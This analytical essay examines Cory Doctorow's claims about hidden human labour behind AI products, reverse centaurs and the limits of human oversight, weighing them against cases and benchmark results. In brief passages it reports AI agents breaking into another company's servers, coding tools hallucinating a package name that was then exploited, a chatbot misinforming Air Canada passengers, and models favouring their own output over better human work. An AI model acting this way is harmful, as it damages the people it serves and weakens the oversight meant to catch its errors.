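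If the allegations are true, Nate is a purer example of Potemkin AI than anything in Doctorow's posts about Cruise or Amazon. It also fits his first explanation for the hype, that a company sells the promise of AI and then hires people to do what the software can't. Saniger had bought AI technology and employed data scientists to develop it, but prosecutors say it could never complete purchases consistently. In late 2021 he allegedly had engineers build simple bots to handle some orders, after telling investors that Nate did not use bots.

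*The First Real Test* (2026), a review of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes how Saniger defended Nate after a June 2022 news article questioned its use of AI. He allegedly said that Nate used people only for payment risks, labeling, training and certain "edge cases". Kumar's description of Just Walk Out is very similar. An honest company with a working system would say the same thing, so the similarity does not suggest that Amazon committed fraud. But the explanation is of little use without a figure for how often people step in, and Amazon has kept that figure private.

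Saniger pleaded not guilty, and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). In June 2026, Quinn Emanuel said the criminal and civil cases were still in their early stages, with a conference in the criminal case due on 5 November. It called the matter the first AI-disclosure case to head toward trial instead of a settlement. Nate collapsed in 2023.

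### Builder.ai, where the exposure was false

Builder.ai, a start-up backed by Microsoft, sold custom apps and websites with the help of an AI product called Natasha. When the company went bankrupt in 2025, news sites and social media reported that Natasha had really been 700 engineers in India pretending to be an AI.

The Pragmatic Engineer repeated the claim that Builder.ai had used 700 engineers to fake its AI, then investigated it in *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*. Former engineers said that a team of about 15 had built a real code generator. It passed a customer's request to language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, planned the work, wrote tests and code, and submitted the code only if the tests passed. The newsletter also points out that using people to fake this would have made little sense, because a person might need 10 to 30 minutes to write what a user had asked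 for, and by 2024 any engineer under pressure to answer faster would have used a language model.

Builder.ai did use between about 500 and 1,000 human programmers, hired through outsourcing companies in India, Vietnam, Romania and elsewhere, to build apps for clients. According to the newsletter, this is probably where the 700 came from. But the company had not hidden them. In its 2021 marketing, Natasha promised that "me and my network of geeks" would build the customer's app. Some customers may still have overestimated how much of the work was automatic, especially after the company began calling Natasha an "always-on software development partner" in 2023.

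The former engineers have a reason to defend Natasha, because they fear the story will harm their careers. Their account is still much better evidence than the viral claim, which the Financial Times traced to an X post by a self-described crypto enthusiast with no record of reporting. But the argument about language models applies only to the later years, so it doesn't show how much Natasha automated when it first appeared in 2021.

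The better-supported allegations against Builder.ai are about its accounts. The Financial Times reported that the company had cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million, and its 2023 figure from $180 million to about $45 million. Investors could have lost their money because of overstated revenue whether people or software wrote the code.

Doctorow does not appear to have written about Builder.ai, but the case shows a risk in his advice to critics. He wanted them to say that companies were probably lying about their robots, and in 2025 many people said this about Builder.ai without checking. The claim spread to a newsletter writer with more than 500,000 LinkedIn followers and from there to news sites, much as exaggerated claims about what AI can do spread.

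## What Doctorow concludes about AI's abilities and about wages, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024, the month the Amazon story spread, Doctorow turned from people who secretly do a machine's work to people whose employers openly assign them to review its output and catch its errors. The industry calls such a reviewer a "human in the loop". He thinks this arrangement can't deliver the savings AI companies promise.

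### Centaurs and reverse centaurs

Doctorow borrows two terms from automation theory. A centaur is a person helped by a machine, such as a driver whose car beeps when another vehicle is in the blind spot. A reverse centaur is a person who has to assist a machine. One of his usual examples is the Amazon warehouse picker, who stands still while robotic shelves roll up and a buzzing wristband signals which item to move.

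Doctorow's radiology example shows how the same software can produce either arrangement. In *How to Think About AI*, a June 2026 Democracy Now! interview, he imagines a hospital with ten radiologists who together cost $3 million a year and each read 100 X-rays a day. As centaurs, they keep their jobs, and the hospital pays another $1 million for software that suggests a second look a couple of times a day, which improves care but makes it more expensive. In the reverse-centaur version, the hospital fires nine of them, saving $2.7 million before paying the AI company, and has the tenth approve the software's reports and take the blame when a patient dies.

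Doctorow exaggerates when he says this last radiologist would be clicking OK "a hundred times a minute". On his own figures, 1,000 X-rays in an eight-hour day would leave about 29 seconds for each, down from nearly five minutes. He doesn't predict that this will happen to radiologists, who are scarce enough to dictate how they use new tools. He also calls the evidence that AI can spot tumors people miss "pretty credible".

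He also uses the two terms to explain why people disagree so sharply about AI. Solove (2026), in *Cory Doctorow's The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, quotes Doctorow's view that people who call a tool useless have usually had it imposed on them, while those who love it chose it themselves. This is plausible, but people who choose their own tools also choose the tasks, presumably ones the software does well, so their satisfaction may come as much from the software's abilities as from their freedom.

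### The argument of April 2024

Doctorow made his case in two posts, Pluralistic's *Humans are not perfectly vigilant* and a longer essay on Pluralistic about three weeks later. The argument has five steps:

1. AI costs so much to build and run that the industry needs customers who will pay a lot. People who illustrate their Dungeons & Dragons characters or translate a conversation on holiday can live with errors, but they won't pay much.
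2. The valuable uses, such as writing software, driving cars and reading X-rays, are very sensitive to error, so they need supervisors.
3. The customer saves money only if the supervisors are fewer or cheaper than the workers they replace. A software company gains nothing if it replaces one programmer with an AI and two people who read the AI's code.
4. People miss rare errors. American airport screeners are good at finding shampoo bottles, Doctorow writes, but miss nearly every gun and bomb that testers smuggle past them. He calls this automation blindness.
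5. AI errors resemble correct output. A language model produces likely text, so its mistakes tend to be the likeliest-looking ways of being wrong.

If he is right, the customer can have careful checking, which uses up the savings, or quick checking, which lets errors through.

There is strong evidence that people are poor supervisors of automated systems. Doctorow's October 2024 Pluralistic post, *AI's "human in the loop" isn't*, summarizes a 2022 paper in which the policy scholar Ben Green compared government rules requiring human oversight of algorithms with research on how overseers behave. Even experts defer to automated systems against their own knowledge, and they get out of practice when they see only the system's conclusions. Showing them its reasoning makes them more deferential, and the effects persist after training and explicit warnings. Green wrote about government algorithms,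 not chatbots, but the weaknesses he describes are those of the human overseers.

In his 2026 book, Doctorow cites a study in The Lancet of doctors who lost skill after routinely using AI to help them read colonoscopies. The study complicates his distinction because the AI assisted these doctors, which would seem to make them centaurs. Being in charge of the machine may therefore not protect a worker from automation blindness.

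His support for the claim about AI's errors is weaker. His main example is a nonexistent software library (a package of ready-made code) called "huggingface-cli". AI coding tools kept referring to it because the real library's name broke the usual naming pattern. A security researcher published a harmless package under the false name, and developers at numerous companies installed it. A human reviewer could easily miss such an error because it looks right, but a simple program could catch it by comparing every library name with an approved list.

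Doctorow gives an example of human checking that works. The Internet Archive, a digital library, was scanning journals on microfiche, and someone had to mark the first page, last page and index of every issue. AI now picks out these pages and a person confirms them, so a job that might have taken years is moving very quickly. Errors do little harm in this work, and confirming a page takes far less time than finding it. His argument applies best to work that takes about as long to check as to do.

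### When checking cancels the savings

Suppose a worker costs $1 a minute and takes five minutes per case, while AI does each case for 50 cents. The figures below are invented and include only errors the worker wouldn't have made.

| Arrangement | Wages and software | Extra errors missed | Total if an error costs $100 | Total if an error costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | $5.00 | none | $5.00 | $5.00 |
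| AI, 30-second check | $1.00 | 1 in 100 | $2.00 | $11.00 |
| AI, 3-minute check | $3.50 | 1 in 1,000 | $3.60 | $4.50 |
| AI, 5-minute check | $5.50 | none | $5.50 | $5.50 |

Two results support Doctorow. Checking cancels the savings once it takes more than four and a half minutes, or 90% of the time the work used to take. The quick check looks worthwhile when errors are minor, but it is the worst choice in the table when they are serious.

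The three-minute check counts against his argument, because it saves money even when an error costs $1,000. He would reply that a tired reviewer facing errors that look correct can't keep misses to one in 1,000 in three minutes, or perhaps at all. His general argument can't settle that, because the answer depends on the job and may be very different for X-rays and computer code.

The figures in the last two columns also hold only if the company pays for its mistakes. If customers bear the cost instead, the quick check saves the company $4 a case, however much harm it does.

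### The salesman and Air Canada

Doctorow often says that AI can't do your job, but a salesman can still persuade your boss that it can and get you fired. He was using this slogan on Pluralistic by 1 April 2024. It combines a claim about what the software can do with a claim about what managers will believe. Layoffs are evidence only for the claim about managers, because an employer could fire the same number of people whether the software worked or a salesman was persuasive.

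Doctorow cites Air Canada as an example of how replacing workers with AI can be profitable even when the AI does the job badly. In his account, the airline replaced customer service staff with chatbots that gave passengers false information, which cost them hundreds of dollars. Only one passenger sought his money back, and it took him ten weeks of internal reviews and then more weeks of dealing with a regulator. Doctorow infers that hundreds or thousands of others lost money and gave up. He offers no count, and one complaint can't establish how many there were, but he is right that a bad chatbot can cost a company less than a good employee if hardly anyone claims a refund.

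This is an important exception to his argument, because it lets AI companies find paying customers without solving the supervision problem. In 2024 he doubted that enough companies could behave this way for long, and he expected a backlash from competition authorities.

By October 2025 Doctorow was treating the exception as a general rule. In Pluralistic's *When AI prophecy fails*, he wrote that the jobs AI can replace are those that companies have already given up on doing well. If a company has moved its customer service to an overseas call center whose staff have no power to fix anything, it can replace them with chatbots that are just as unhelpful and even cheaper. Here the software really has replaced people, including the low-paid foreign workers he had earlier found behind supposedly automatic products.

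### Do the remaining workers cost more or less?

In his two main cases from early 2024, Doctorow reached opposite conclusions about wages, saying that Cruise's remote staff cost more than drivers and that Amazon's reviewers cost less than clerks. He never offers a rule for predicting whether the hidden workers will cost more or less.

Waymo's remote agents in the Philippines advise moving cars. That doesn't fit the possible rule that dangerous work needs skilled local supervisors, while work that can wait goes wherever labor is cheapest.

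In his later writing, Doctorow usually expects pay to fall. In his July 2026 post *AI solipsists and AI cynics*, he describes the industry as promising mass unemployment and lower wages for the few who keep their jobs. In *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI*, a review of his book, Jain writes that Doctorow doesn't expect this unemployment to happen. Instead, he fears that employers will dismiss their most expensive and self-assured staff and keep insecure juniors as "AI babysitters".

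Doctorow offers little evidence about pay. In the October 2025 post, he quoted an economics paper's finding that AI had "no significant impact on workers' earnings, recorded hours, or wages". He used it to argue that AI wasn't producing the promised results, but it is equally evidence against the idea that AI was already pushing wages down, though it could still do so later.

### From hidden workers to supervised ones

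Doctorow's book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, published in June 2026, centers on supervised workers. Front Porch Republic's *LLMs as the Worst of Both Worlds* (2026), a mostly favorable review, describes automation blindness and the human in the loop as major themes. The reviewer wishes Doctorow had explained more of how he reached his conclusions. The book again discusses Cruise's remote staff, this time to help explain how General Motors tried to raise its share price by looking like a technology company.

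Doctorow's arguments in the posts that followed depend even less on hidden workers. In July he argued that some investors don't believe AI can do the work but are betting that bosses will buy it anyway, which would raise share prices long enough for them to sell. *Why businesses lie about AI* (Doctorow, 2026), published in August, is about deception by the companies that buy AI. It relies on Nikhil Suresh, a technology consultant who says he hasn't seen one successful AI project at a large company in a year and a half. Suresh says executives announce successes anyway, because anyone who admits failure risks being fired.

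Suresh's testimony is a poor test of what AI can do. It comes from one consultancy's clients and from people he won't identify. He also says most companies are "terminally bad" at running software projects of any kind. A company that can't install ordinary software would probably fail with a very capable AI too.

Doctorow's September post, *LLMs are real, AI is fake* (2026), is the closest to his old argument. It discusses AI agents that broke into another company's servers, and argues that the chatbot wasn't really directing the operation. A simple program kept prompting it for likely next steps, ran them and reported the results. The argument resembles his Mechanical Turk story, except that the hidden part is an ordinary script instead of a chess master. But if no person is hidden inside, the machine is doing the work. Its results are just as real when we know that the system consists of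 a chatbot and a short program.

Supervised workers have therefore largely replaced hidden ones, which changes what Doctorow has to prove. People secretly typing a chatbot's replies are direct evidence that the software can't do the job, but a radiologist checking AI reports is evidence only that the software sometimes errs, or that the hospital fears it might. To conclude from the radiologist's role that "AI can't do your job", Doctorow needs evidence about how often the software errs and whether it is improving.

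Doctorow sometimes suggests that the question of whether AI can do your job is a distraction. Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* summarizes him as calling worry about it a "blind alley". His advice to organize and bargain over how employers use AI might well be good whatever the answer. But he does answer the question in the slogan, and workers would bargain differently with an employer who was bluffing than with one who could manage without them.

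### Can AI do the job?

In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and measured how often the results were at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models. Doctorow wrote in October 2025 that AI couldn't do our jobs, and the index results at the time nearly supported him. Thirteen months later, the best score was more than sixteen times as high.

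A client who gave Fable 5.2 a hundred such projects could still expect about 59 inadequate results, and somebody would have to check all hundred to find them. The new models haven't removed this supervision problem, which Doctorow described in his 2024 essays, but they have made his slogan false for a large and growing share of freelance projects.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) supports him better. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. The models tended to settle for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better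 human work, which weakens the case for replacing human checkers with AI.

The two results are compatible. Epoch AI's standard may be higher, and a freelance project usually comes with a brief and a clear end, while a researcher has to decide what is worth finding. Doctorow's slogan holds up better for jobs that depend on this kind of judgment.

Doctorow's technical reasons have held up less well than his conclusion. In October 2025 he argued that AI can't do software engineering because it loses track of context, and that each increase in context requires an "exponential" increase in computation. In the standard design, the relevant computation grows with the square of the context length, which is much slower than exponential growth. And a system with "no object permanence", as he put it, would have trouble completing two in five freelance projects.

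He was also too sweeping about science. In April 2024 he wrote that claims of superhuman scientific insight from AI "keep on shattering" when experts test them. As an example, he called Google DeepMind's announcement of millions of new materials a hoax, citing materials scientists who found nothing "credible, useful and novel" in the samples they reviewed. If they are right, DeepMind greatly overstated the value of its list, but "hoax" implies an intent to deceive that he doesn't demonstrate.

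In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026). The proof passes the test Doctorow proposed, review by experts in the field, though it doesn't support the materials claim. It is also hard to reconcile with his remark two months later that AI tools produce "the statistically average answer", since mathematicians had not found this one in eighty years. Experts could check the proof because it sets out every step, whereas a predicted material may need laboratory work before anyone knows whether it is useful.

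### Is human help only a stage?

In *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, the writer Daniel Miessler (2025) likes the image of the reverse centaur but thinks Doctorow has mistaken a stage for a permanent condition. His example is Amazon's delivery drivers. First a person drives the van, then looks after a van that mostly drives itself, then is needed only occasionally, and finally a robot does everything. The reverse centaur appears about three-quarters of the way through this process. Miessler expects most jobs to disappear for good, and thinks Doctorow does harm by telling people that AI is a passing phase.

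The rise in the Remote Labor Index and Waymo's statement that its cars now send fewer requests for help per mile both fit Miessler's account. Neither shows that the need for people will reach zero, since the remaining cases may be the hardest. Miessler gives no dates, and a stage that lasts twenty years would take up much of a driver's working life.

Doctorow is probably right that reviewers become less vigilant and catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, but he doesn't discuss how better AI can still reduce the number they miss. If an AI errs in 2% of cases and its reviewer misses half of the errors, one case in 100 goes wrong. If better software cuts the error rate to 0.2% and a bored reviewer misses 90% of the errors, fewer than one case in 500 goes wrong. The reviewer's job is then more tedious and less useful, and the employer has more reason to abolish it.

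Doctorow does not appear to have answered Miessler directly. He comes closest in *Cory Doctorow* (McGuirk, 2026), an interview for the magazine Red Pepper, where he says that stories about AI becoming godlike encourage people to assume today's faults will disappear. "That isn't a real argument," he says. "It's wishful thinking." He is right that a prediction of superintelligence is no evidence that chatbots will stop making mistakes, but Miessler's case depends only on continued improvement at ordinary work, not on superintelligence.

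The book's argument against superintelligence has a similar gap. Doctorow writes that a conscious being isn't a "word-guessing app" with more words and computing power. But a program doesn't have to be conscious to read an X-ray or write code, so doubts about machine consciousness don't help predict which jobs it could do. It matters more whether models keep getting more reliable as developers add data and computing power. In April 2024 Doctorow listed the claim that they will among those the industry's value depends on, and said he didn't know enough about AI to judge the dispute. He argued instead that good training data would become scarce and expensive as AI-written text filled the web. That could have slowed progress, but it didn't prevent the gains of the next two and a half years.
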